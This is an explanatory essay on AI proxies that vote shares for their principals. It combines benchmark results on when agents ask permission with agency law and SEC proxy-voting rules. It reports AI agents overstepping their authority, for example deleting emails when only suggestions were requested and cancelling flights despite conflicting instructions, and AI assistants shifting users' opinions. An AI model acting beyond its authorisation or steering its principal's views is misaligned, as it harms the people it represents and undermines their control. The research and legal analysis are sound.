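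To test whether agreement with the students was a good measure, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule after looking at the scenarios. It requests a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest missing information. Otherwise, it asks for permission if one of 14 risky-sounding words appears outside the instruction, and acts if none does. The rule agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded as intended in 22 to 34 of them.

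A proxy could therefore look careful in a test just by reacting to alarming words. The voice proposal might reach it under the title "Call-recording policy", which contains no such words. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed with the students most often, acted equally often in both versions of all 12 pairs where one version made a mistake more serious. An agent like that would have trouble following a rule to ask about important questions.

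The models were much better at detecting when nobody had asked for an action. For example, an agent has good grounds to move a meeting if the user told it to, but not if she only wanted to hear about conflicts in her calendar. Removing the request cut the models' rate of acting by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. The models' strictness may not help the shareholder, though, because she has told her proxy to vote, so a vote on the voice proposal looks like something she requested.

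Every model chose to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with no proposed action to judge. Each task included simulated tools, one of which let the model ask the user at any point. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but it ended only 4.2% of the tasks by asking the user anything. Another Gemini model went from 40.0% to 6.7%. It isn't clear why the rates fell, because several things changed between the two tests, including the format of the answer. But a developer who wants to know how often a proxy will consult its principal should evidently watch it vote instead of asking it what it would do.

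DelegationBench tests judgments about permission for everyday actions such as sending messages, buying things and editing code, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can recognise an unresolved conflict between its user's values. The three students are a narrow reference group, and they agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act. Thirteen of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility changed something besides the intended feature, so the results for those two features are less certain than the result for unrequested actions.

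### Overstepping and failing to stop

A benchmark of agents at work suggests that the ones that ask stay closer to their instructions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and built 286 tasks from them. In their opening illustration, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent deletes some. Nothing important is lost, but she had asked only for suggestions.

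Four models attempted the tasks under various settings and exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it didn't. This is only an association, since an agent careful enough to ask may be careful in other ways, but it persisted after adjusting for the model, its settings and the subject of the task. Giving models more time to reason made almost no difference. In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted in their files or messages (17.6%).

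The simulated user in these tests followed a near-fixed script and refused any proposal outside the agent's authority. Zhang and colleagues note that a real person may be swayed by how an agent frames its request, or may tire of confirming requests. A shareholder who approves nearly every request would provide much less protection than the script did.

What prompts an agent to ask matters as well as how often it asks. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a project. They varied how clearly the instruction described the action, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than they should have in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and software.

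Agents asked more often as the target became less clear. Vague intentions had a less consistent effect. Claude Code, running a small model, asked in 63.1% of runs at the second-vaguest level but only 49.6% at the vaguest. Greater potential damage barely changed how often agents asked. Ji and colleagues think this is because a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which branch to delete. When the whole intention is vague, the agent has nothing specific to ask about, and danger alone doesn't show it what information is missing.

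This is discouraging for unconsidered questions. The voice proposal has a specific company, ballot and pair of options, so nothing looks missing. But the proxy lacks the shareholder's view of how to trade consent against savings, and it may not notice this unless its developer has told it to check. The models in that study were mostly small and are no longer new, but the explanation could easily apply to better ones.

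The software around a model may affect how often it asks. One of OpenAI's coding models asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own program and 10.5% in another company's, perhaps because OpenAI's program offered a clearer way to ask. But the models in DelegationBench rarely used a tool for asking, even though it was available throughout the tasks.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents hold back when they should, either by refusing or by asking for clarification. The two tasks in each of its 263 pairs differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back.

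The agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, getting both versions right in 67% of pairs. That fell to 33% when the instructions contained conflicting constraints and 28% when the agents came across conflicting evidence. The shareholder's wishes for low costs and for workers to have a say are closer to a conflict than to a missing tool. Her case may be even harder to spot than the conflicts in these tests, because she never stated the second wish as an instruction.

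Agents sometimes noticed a problem and carried on anyway. When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool's output had already shown it to the agent. Some agents cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A proxy's developer should therefore connect any alarm for new questions to the voting software, so that the software delays the vote until the shareholder replies or the proxy's fallback applies.

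### Written rules

Agents do much better when someone gives them an explicit rule. Pochampally tested three of the models on cases where a written policy determined whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six mistakes were unnecessary questions. This is another reason for the shareholder to reserve whole subjects for herself, such as every vote on employees, although her proxy would still have to recognise those votes.

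Most proxies will also follow the general rules of the company that made the underlying model. OpenAI publishes its rules for how models should behave in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to what people intend and subject to their oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand what someone wants.

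The Spec comes close to discussing unconsidered questions directly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which takes instructions only literally will fail in cases its users "did not fully anticipate". The passage also warns against a model that privately decides what someone really wants. The model should consider how the person might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and may raise these points with her, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and ask for clarification as needed.

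That rule is awkward for a value proxy, whose job is to act on predictions. The proxy can still follow it if the shareholder has authorised it to vote on predictions and it doesn't present those votes as her decisions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

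Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment and character than on rules. Under it, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, attend to people's deeper goals without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a reply can delay a long task, the constitution suggests finding ways to put a question to someone while continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

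Both companies wrote their documents mainly for assistants that carry out someone's request. A voting proxy gets its questions from companies and DAOs, and it may not have heard from its principal for months. I think the developer of a proxy should therefore specify which subjects it must always ask its principal about and what happens if the principal doesn't answer, since these documents leave both to judgment.

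### Views that form in the answering

Even if the proxy asks at the right time, the shareholder may not have had an answer in mind beforehand. Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person works it out while answering or choosing. In an example from Fortune (2021), people are unlikely to know how much extra they would pay for a somewhat more attractive toaster until they are buying one. Many of the things that influence them, such as a review or a new model on the shelf, reach them only then.

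The best-known evidence comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They used pairs of bets like these:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Lose otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Bigger bet | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

Lichtenstein and Slovic found that many people chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize when they had to value each separately. Someone who does this seems to prefer each bet to the other. Their explanation is that people use different methods for the two tasks. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers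 playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

The shareholder could do something similar. If her proxy asks whether the company should use its employees' voices, she may think mainly about the employees. If it asks how much the company would have to save to justify using them, she has to answer in money, which may make money count for more. The proxy might predict her answers to both questions accurately and still have no basis for choosing which one to act on.

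The order of questions also affects the answers. In a 1948 American survey reported by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, about 37% of respondents said the United States should let in reporters from Communist countries and allow them to send back the news as they saw it. About 73% said so if they had first been asked the same question about American reporters in Communist countries. The earlier question seems to have made people think about fairness. If the proxy has just asked the shareholder about three proposals to cut costs, she might well think of the voice proposal as a fourth cost-cutting proposal.

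People can still have real preferences despite such effects. The shareholder would presumably support a cheap lobbying report however her proxy asked. The effects should be strongest where her values conflict or she has thought least, which is also where the proxy most needs to ask. There may be no neutral way to ask about those subjects, but some ways of asking give her a better chance of reaching a view she will stand by.

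For an important vote, the proxy could test this by asking her in two ways, some days apart. If she opposes using the recordings but also names a saving that would change her mind, the proxy can compare that amount with what the company expects to save. If her answers conflict, it can show her both and let her resolve the conflict. Asking twice takes more of her time, so it makes sense only for a few votes a year.

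### When an AI system does the asking

A language model can influence a person's view while helping them express it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set to suggest text favouring one side. People with the assistant were more likely to argue its side in their posts, and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards had shifted the same way.

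Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied more than 2,500 participants in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* and found similar shifts on other public issues. Most people who used the assistant didn't notice its bias or its effect on them. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not remove the effect.

These researchers made their assistants one-sided on purpose, which a developer presumably wouldn't do. But a proxy that opens with "Given your dislike of high costs, you would probably support this" is also suggesting how its principal's answer should begin. If its guess is the model's default, it could unintentionally nudge thousands of principals the same way. The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so they don't show how long the shifts last.

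A leading question can also corrupt the proxy's data, much as it would if the proxy counted its own votes as its principal's. If the proxy shows the principal its guess and she goes along with it, its measured accuracy rises and it becomes less likely to ask next time, even if it has learned only that she tends to agree with it.

Some influence is welcome. The proxy has helped the shareholder if she changes her mind because it tells her that the recordings can identify individual employees, but not if she changes it because the yes button is bigger. A useful check from Claude's constitution is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing a person in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

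### Asking the shareholder well

A good question begins with a short, neutral statement of what would change and for whom. For the voice proposal, the proxy might ask, "This proposal would let the company train AI on recordings of its employees' voices, including recordings it already has. Should the company be allowed to do this?" The proxy could then say what it doesn't know, such as whether employees could refuse.

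Small changes in wording can greatly affect people's answers. When Donald Rugg compared two versions of a survey question in 1941, 54% of Americans said the country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, but 75% said it should not "allow" them. The two answers mean nearly the same thing, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Since a single answer can't show whether the wording influenced a principal, a proxy could ask half of its questions as "should the company be allowed to do this?" and half as "should the company be stopped from doing this?", then check whether the answers differ with the wording.

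If the question is important, she should also see the best arguments on each side, preferably in the words of people who hold them. The company might describe what the savings would pay for, and an employee might describe hearing a copy of his own voice. Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, give a random sample of citizens balanced briefings and time to discuss them, and their opinions often change. This shows that the arguments make a difference, though not that the later opinions are better. Someone also has to choose the arguments, and if the proxy's own model writes both sides, it may write a more persuasive case for the side it is biased towards. Using the official statements for and against a proposal, where they exist, would reduce that risk.

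The proxy should keep its guess to itself until she has answered. The experiments on writing assistants support this indirectly, since a warning didn't undo the influence of a suggestion people had already seen. Withholding the guess also lets the developer test it fairly, and people who dislike being predicted aren't provoked into answering the other way. Afterwards, the proxy can say that it expected a yes because of her votes on cost. She can then correct its reasoning or reconsider her own.

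An exception may be justified when the proxy is only checking a straightforward inference. For the cheap proposal to publish water use, telling her "You have supported every proposal like this, so I'll vote yes unless you object" saves her time and probably does little harm. I wouldn't extend the exception to a question on which her values conflict.

"I have no view" should be among the options, because people often produce a view when a question seems to require one. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about a farm trade bill that hardly anyone could have known about. About three in ten gave an opinion when the interviewer didn't mention the possibility of having none, compared with about one in ten when the interviewer did. However, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) found signs that some people choose the no-opinion option to avoid the effort of thinking. If the principal chooses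 it, the proxy could therefore ask whether she wants to read more, have the proxy abstain, or let it use its own judgment, so that it knows what to do without inventing an opinion for her.

Each message should contain only one kind of question. When an agent in DelegationBench's tasks asked something, Pochampally always replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." After a simple request for permission, the agent went ahead 97.5% of the time. The rate was 65.0% if it had offered an alternative and 33.3% if it had asked about timing, presumably because a yes didn't answer those questions. A yes wouldn't clearly answer "Should I vote yes, or would you rather wait for the company's report?" either, because it combines a request for permission with a question about timing.

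Finally, the shareholder needs a limit on how often her proxy can interrupt her. Models in Pochampally's tests held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have gone ahead. At that rate, a proxy with 500 familiar votes would interrupt her roughly 95 to 145 times. Judging by the 93% figure, people who face that many prompts may approve them without reading. I know of no good evidence on the right limit for a voting proxy, so she should be able to set it herself, perhaps at ten questions a season. If the proxy then has fifteen questions, it should list the other five for her, along with her instructions for when it can't ask, rather than quietly voting its best guess.

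## How agency law and proxy voting treat matters nobody foresaw

Lawyers have dealt for centuries with agents who can't reach the people they act for. Agency law covers brokers, buyers and anyone else who acts for another person, and it has rules for what they may do when their instructions don't cover a situation. Proxy voting law applies similar ideas to shareholders and adds precise rules for matters that come up after a shareholder has signed her proxy form.

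### Authority has to come from the principal

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. According to the institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants. That belief must accord with "the principal's manifestations to the agent", meaning the words or conduct that express her wishes to it.

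Even if the shareholder's proxy is nearly certain how she would vote on the voice proposal, it doesn't meet this standard unless it also has grounds for believing that she wants it to cast that vote. Those grounds have to come from her dealings with the proxy. Suppose its best evidence of her view is an email in which she told her sister that employers shouldn't keep recordings of their staff. The email doesn't show that she wants the proxy to vote on the matter, and she may have told the proxy only that it could read her email to learn what she cares about.

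The proxy can't legally be an agent, because the Restatement's comments treat computer programs as tools of the people who use them. The legal agent, if there is one, would be the company that runs the proxy. Agency rules are still a useful guide for the proxy's developer, since courts developed them for people in much the same position as the proxy.

An agent's authority extends beyond the literal words of an instruction. Open Casebook quotes a section of the Restatement that also covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, and gives the example of a friend who agrees to fix your brakes. He can presumably order the parts, but he can't open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Courts can stretch this idea quite far. The American Law Institute describes *Dye v. Tamko*, in which roofers opened packs of shingles that had contract terms on the wrapping. The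 court held the homeowners to those terms, which they had probably never thought about, because buying and opening shingles was part of the job they had given the roofers.

If the shareholder asked her proxy to handle "proposals like these 20", her request would surely cover logging in to the voting site and downloading the company's filings. A judgement about workers' consent is harder to see as a step towards anything she asked for.

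A proxy's prediction of what its principal wants can end its authority but can't create it. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority stops when circumstances arise from which it should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". Suppose the shareholder told her proxy to support anything that saves money, and a newspaper then reveals that the company has been selling its recordings to advertisers. If the proxy predicts that she wouldn't want her instruction to cover the voice proposal any more, it should stop and ask her. It shouldn't use that prediction to vote no, because she never authorised a no vote.

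A principal can agree to conduct that would otherwise breach her agent's duty of loyalty, but only if she agrees to a specific act or to a type of act she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Terms of service that allowed "any vote the system considers appropriate" would therefore do little to protect a company that voted her shares to help its own business partner.

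Agents must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that matter to their work or that they know the principal would want. This duty helps when a proxy is unsure whether it may act, because it can tell its principal about the voice proposal without predicting her views. She can waive the duty if she doesn't want to be told.

Finally, a principal can approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The law then treats the act as if she had authorised it from the start, provided she knew the important facts when she approved it. Ratification suits purchases better than votes, because her objection will usually come too late once the company has counted the votes. If the proxy tells her about a vote before the polls close, she can still let it stand or change it. Silence can count as approval when someone who knew the facts would have been expected to object. But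 she can't learn the facts from an email she never opened, so a proxy can't assume that she approves of every vote she hasn't corrected.

### What a proxy card can authorise

US companies usually send their shareholders a proxy card before the annual meeting. A shareholder who signs it authorises the people named on it, often company executives, to vote her shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, limits that authority in Rule 14a-4.

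The rule's text, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires the card to identify each matter separately and offer boxes for approval, disapproval and abstention on most of them. The executives have to follow any box she marks. If she signs the card but leaves a box blank, they can still vote her shares on that item, as long as the card states in bold type how they will do it. The SEC's *Comments on Rulemaking Petition* lists letters about a request to end this practice, but the rule still allowed it in January 2025. The argument for this practice is that she saw the question and the default together. But she may have left the box blank because she had no view, and the company then counts her as agreeing with its board.

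The rule is stricter about matters that aren't on the card. For an annual meeting, the executives can use their own judgement on a matter if the company didn't hear about it in time and the proxy materials warned shareholders that this might happen. Unless the company has set its own deadline, "in time" means at least 45 days before the anniversary of the previous year's mailing. A company that mailed its materials on 15 April last year has a cut-off of 1 March. If an investor gives notice of the voice proposal on 20 March, the executives can vote the shareholder's shares as they see fit. For other meetings, the test is whether the people asking for proxies knew of the matter a reasonable time beforehand.

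If notice arrives on 10 February instead, the executives can use their discretion only if the company tells shareholders what the proposal is and how it intends to vote. They lose this discretion if the investor follows the rule's procedure for sending his own proxy materials to enough shareholders to carry the proposal. They keep some discretion over minor business, such as approving the minutes, and over proposals the company has properly excluded from its materials under a separate rule.

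The deadline makes sense because discretion is a substitute for asking. On 20 March it may be too late to print new cards, so either the executives use their judgement or her shares go unvoted. On 10 February the company could have added a line with three boxes. If it could vote her shares even when it had time to ask her, it would have a reason to leave awkward proposals off the card.

A personal proxy can reach its principal in seconds, so on this reasoning it has much less need for discretion than the executives do. It could use discretion on the voice proposal only if the proposal came up so late, or she was so hard to reach, that it had no real chance to ask. This reasoning assumes that asking takes little effort. A company can add a line to a card with almost no effort, but a proxy with hundreds of votes can exhaust its principal's patience by asking about them.

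Rule 14a-4 also limits how long the authority lasts. A card can't cover more than one meeting, or any annual meeting after the next one. If the company wants to vote her shares the following year, it has to send her new materials and ask again. The rule applies to people who solicit proxies from shareholders, so it probably doesn't cover a shareholder whose own software fills in the card for her. Her proxy could still similarly ask her to renew its permission every year.

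The SEC has proposed making a company's discretion to vote shareholders' shares depend less on whether a matter was unforeseen. Under the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), proposed in September, companies would no longer have a federal duty to include shareholders' proposals in their proxy materials. They would also gain wider discretion to vote on proposals they left out, but each shareholder could bar the company from using that discretion with her shares. SEC chairman Paul Atkins argues in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* (2026) that this would give shareholders more control, because they currently cannot opt out when a company has discretion.

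He is right about the present rule, but much depends on what happens to shareholders who don't tick the box. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists two alternatives the agency considered: reversing the default and giving each proposal its own box. Under the version the agency chose, a shareholder who overlooks the box would let the company vote her shares on the voice proposal, even if the company had known about it for months.

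### Shares that come with no instructions

Many shareholders never send voting instructions. Most individual investors hold their shares through a broker, and Rule 452 of the New York Stock Exchange lets the broker vote those shares without instructions only on "routine" matters, such as approving the company's choice of auditors. The broker can do this if the customer hasn't sent instructions by the tenth day before the meeting. Brokers have traditionally voted these shares the way management recommends.

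The list of routine matters has become much shorter. In 2009 the SEC approved a change that removed uncontested director elections from the list at the start of 2010. Votes on executive pay came off later that year, after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2012 the exchange stopped treating several kinds of governance changes as routine, such as making it easier for shareholders to call a special meeting, even when the board supported them.

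These changes happened because regulators had come to see the matters as too important for someone else to decide by default. They were not a response to brokers getting worse at predicting what their customers wanted, since brokers had never tried to predict it.

The 2012 change could also make it harder to pass governance reforms, many of which gave shareholders more power. A company's charter might require approval by a majority of all its shares, and brokers' votes had helped proposals reach that number. Without them, a reform that nearly every voter supported could fail because too few shareholders voted.

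Rule 452 works largely by listing what brokers may not vote on. The list includes proposals the board opposes, but it might not include a board-backed proposal of an entirely new kind. Someone at the exchange would have to classify the voice proposal, and until then brokers might be allowed to vote on it. A list of subjects therefore doesn't remove the problem of unconsidered questions, because its writers can't foresee everything either.

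### When abstaining helps one side

The effect of abstaining depends on how the company counts votes, so it may be a less modest choice than it seems for a proxy that doesn't know what its principal wants.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, and its meeting is valid only if holders of at least 501 take part, a minimum known as a quorum. On the voice proposal, holders of 230 shares vote yes, holders of 210 vote no and holders of 40 abstain. Brokers hold another 60 shares for customers who sent no instructions. The brokers vote these shares on the choice of auditors but can't vote them on the voice proposal, where the shares count as "broker non-votes". Holders of the remaining 460 shares take no part.

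The 60 broker non-votes count towards the quorum, which brings attendance to 540. Without a routine item for the brokers to vote on, attendance would have been 480 and the meeting couldn't have decided anything.

If the company requires only more yes votes than no votes, the proposal passes by 230 to 210. But under the standard rule in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a proposal needs a majority of the shares present and entitled to vote on it. That total includes abstentions but not broker non-votes, so it is 480 here. The proposal needs 241 yes votes and fails. A merger typically requires a majority of all the company's shares, which would be 501, so abstaining or not voting would have the same effect as voting no.

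Staying away also has a different effect from abstaining. Under the Delaware rule, if the holders of the 40 abstaining shares had stayed away, attendance would have been 500 shares, one short of a quorum. If a few more shares had been represented for other business, the meeting would have been valid and the proposal would have passed with 230 votes out of 440.

These rules change the expected loss from abstaining. Suppose there is a 62% chance that the shareholder favours the proposal, and a wrong vote carries a loss of 10. Voting yes then has an expected loss of 3.8. Where an abstention counts as a no, abstaining has the same expected loss as voting no, 6.2, so the proxy would do better to vote yes than to try to stay neutral by abstaining. US companies must disclose in their proxy materials how they count abstentions and broker non-votes, so a proxy can check this before it decides.

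In online organisations, an abstention can instead help a proposal pass. The standard settings of OpenZeppelin's voting software, which many DAOs use, count yes votes and abstentions towards the quorum but exclude no votes.

One small shareholder's abstention will rarely matter. But if a developer runs proxies for thousands of people, those proxies may all find the same proposal hard and abstain together. In the example, 40 abstaining shares are enough to defeat the proposal under the Delaware rule, although 230 shares were voted for it and only 210 against.

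### Instructions that last for years

A standing instruction is given once and governs a shareholder's future votes until she changes or overrides it. ExxonMobil introduced a standing-instruction programme for its individual investors in September 2025. An investor who joins tells the company to vote her shares with the board's recommendations at every future meeting. She can apply the instruction to all matters or exclude contested director elections and major deals such as mergers. ExxonMobil sends her a reminder each year, and she can leave at any time or override the instruction by voting on a particular item herself.

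Rule 14a-4, which limits each proxy card to one meeting, seemed to bar Exxon's programme. Exxon asked the SEC's staff about it, and they replied that they wouldn't recommend enforcement action. A Florida police pension fund sued Exxon the following month, arguing that the programme broke the proxy rules.

Critics objected that investors could give a standing instruction only to support the board. Someone who always wanted more disclosure could not give a standing instruction to vote for it. Exxon's defenders can answer that joining is voluntary and that most of these investors would otherwise not vote at all. The reminders and the right to override are also safeguards, though people who joined to avoid thinking about voting may not use them much.

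Goldman Sachs has since planned a programme too. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that roughly a third of the votes cast at the bank the previous year opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives. Holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote. So of every 100 shares, about 50 were voted for the bonuses, 25 were voted against them and 25 weren't voted. If all the unvoted shares had been under standing instructions to follow the board, the opposition would have fallen from about 33% to 25% of votes cast without anyone changing their mind.

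Rule 452 prevents a broker from voting on executive pay without instructions, because the subject is too important. Under Exxon's programme, an investor who keeps back only mergers and contested elections leaves her vote on pay to the board. It may be reasonable for the programme to cover more subjects than the rule allows, since she agreed to it, unlike the broker's customer. But she may have agreed several years before anyone proposed the bonuses being voted on.

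The same would happen with the voice proposal. "Follow the board" settles every question, including those nobody had thought of when she joined, because it names someone to follow instead of a principle to apply.

A personal proxy could improve on the annual reminder. It could compare the coming season's proposals with those she had seen when she gave the instruction, and begin its message with any new subjects. It could flag recorded voices as new without any information about her views on them.

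### Funds that stop voting or copy other shareholders

Investors in mutual funds are further removed from voting because the fund owns the shares and its manager usually votes them. Managers have long behaved as if they had to vote on everything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026) reprints a speech by Brian Daly, a senior SEC official, who traces this habit to a 1988 Department of Labor letter about pension funds. He says that many managers who invest by formula consider votes on directors or social issues irrelevant to their strategy but vote anyway because it seems "safer", often by adopting the recommendations of a firm that sells voting advice. They can override those recommendations, but Daly remarks that everyone knows how much effort overriding a default takes.

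The SEC's December 2026 *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* clarifies that a manager and a client with a passive strategy, such as tracking an index, can agree that the manager won't vote at all, will always vote "abstain", or will vote only on specified matters. The manager has to disclose the arrangement fully, and the client has to give informed consent. A manager that accepts voting authority has to understand the client's objectives reasonably well and investigate enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information.

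If a contract gives a manager general discretion over a client's investments but doesn't mention voting, the SEC treats the power to vote as implied. A manager who wants less authority has to say so. Silence has the opposite effect under Rule 452.

*SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes the other arrangements in the guidance. Under mirror voting, the manager votes the fund's shares in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders. Under pass-through voting, the fund's own investors state their preferences or choose from a menu of policies, and the fund divides its votes accordingly. Under a hybrid arrangement, the manager votes only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested board elections.

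Each way of staying neutral affects the result differently. Suppose a fund holds 250 of a company's 1,000 shares, and other shareholders cast 390 votes for a proposal and 260 against, with no abstentions:

| What the fund does | Needs a majority of shares present and entitled to vote | Needs a majority of all shares |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't vote | Passes, 390 of 650 | Fails, 390 of 1,000 |
| Abstains | Fails, 390 of 900 | Fails, 390 of 1,000 |
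| Mirrors the other votes | Passes, 540 of 900 | Passes, 540 of 1,000 |

A fund that abstained on everything would help defeat proposals that 60% of the other voters wanted, including many that the company's own board put forward. The guidance mentions abstaining mainly as a way to help companies reach a quorum, and cites an estimate that about 3% of meetings would fall short of one if index funds took no part.

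Mirroring preserves the balance among the people who voted, which makes it the most neutral choice under the majority-of-those-present rule. It also increases their influence, and as more funds mirror, fewer people decide the outcome. In the example, the fund's 250 shares multiply the weight of each of the other 650 shares by 900/650, or about 1.4.

A personal proxy could also mirror how others vote, if the organisation published votes as they came in or let members split their own. Unlike a prediction based on people similar to the shareholder, a mirrored vote isn't an estimate of what she thinks. Mirroring might suit her on a routine matter where she would be content with whatever other shareholders wanted. On the voice proposal, though, it would add her support to views she might reject if asked.

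### Letting an AI system represent the investor

Few fund investors used pass-through voting at first (take-up in Vanguard's pilot was 2%), but participation has grown. Vanguard's programme had 507,000 participants on 31 July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier, according to Almazora. More than 900 funds across the industry offered pass-through voting in the year to June, up from about 400. These totals don't show what share of eligible investors took part, and some of the growth must come from programmes opening to more people. In a survey for Vanguard, 85% of investors said it was important for managers to consider their preferences, but only 55% were strongly interested in a programme that would let them express them.

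Those who do take part mostly choose someone to follow. At Vanguard, 38% of selections, weighted by investment size, were for a policy aligned with company boards, and 28% were for the fund's own policy. Only 1% were for mirror voting. Like Exxon's standing instruction, the two popular policies cover every new question. Many investors may be content with that, although the weighting means these figures mainly reflect people with large holdings.

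Fulay and colleagues would instead have AI representatives apply each investor's own preferences. They hope such models could eventually predict how she would vote with much more time and knowledge, as well as how she would vote now.

That would give her representative much more authority. She may want it to vote as she would now, or as she would after a week of reading, and on the voice proposal these could be opposite votes. The Restatement's test depends on which of these she has told it to do. A fund that offered AI representatives could offer both options, with a separate choice for questions that her stated preferences don't cover. That choice could be to follow the fund's policy, mirror other shareholders, abstain or ask her.

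Some SEC officials are enthusiastic about AI in proxy voting. In his speech, Daly asked his audience to imagine an AI agent that reviews hundreds of companies' proposals, assesses them against "your expressed values" and recommends votes at almost no cost. He called this a near-term reality, and stressed that he was speaking for himself, not the Commission. He also said people would need to train the agents and review their output, and that AI should enhance human judgement without replacing it.

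Daly was speaking to people who advise investment managers, so "your" values could be a manager's rather than the investors'. His phrase also covers only expressed values, so it helps little with the voice proposal. Reviewing the output would help only if the agent marked which recommendations were supported by what the investor had said. The Stanford students' agents got 38% of their votes wrong, and a reviewer would need those marks to know which votes to check.

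Responsibility for those votes would probably stay with the manager. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that Atkins told lawyers in early December that managers remain responsible for voting decisions even when they use advisory firms. He also urged them to rely less on any one source of advice. The same responsibility seems to apply when managers use an AI tool such as JPMorgan's Proxy IQ.

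### Sorting by subject instead of confidence

The rules for brokers and proxy cards depend on the kind of matter, who raised it and whether there was time to ask the shareholder. Without instructions, a broker can vote a customer's shares on the auditors but not on executive pay, however well or little the broker knows her. The rules hardly consider confidence in a prediction of her wishes, which is usually what researchers who build proxies focus on.

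The shareholder can understand a rule such as "never vote on employees without asking me" much more easily than a probability threshold of 0.90, and an outsider can check afterwards whether the proxy obeyed it. The rule works even if the proxy's probabilities are badly wrong, provided the proxy recognises the subject. It also gives the developer no reason to make the proxy overstate its confidence, because a higher probability wouldn't let it vote on anything more.

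The history of Rule 452 shows the drawbacks just as clearly. Lists go out of date, and regulators had to revise this one three times in four years. A subject can also contain both trivial and important questions, so a reserved category for employees would cover both the voice proposal and a proposal to rename the staff newsletter.

Whoever writes the list of reserved matters also has power over the result. Exxon decided which matters its investors could reserve, and it left out pay. A personal proxy's list should come from its principal, but most people will accept whatever list the developer suggests, so that list needs as much scrutiny as a company's.

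The two approaches work better together, as long as the proxy's confidence can only narrow what the list allows. The proxy would ask the shareholder about any kind of matter she hasn't given it permission to vote on, however confident it is. Even with permission, it would ask when its confidence is too low for the stakes, or when something has changed that would probably make her withdraw the permission. Under agency law, too, a prediction of what the principal wants can narrow an agent's authority but not expand it.

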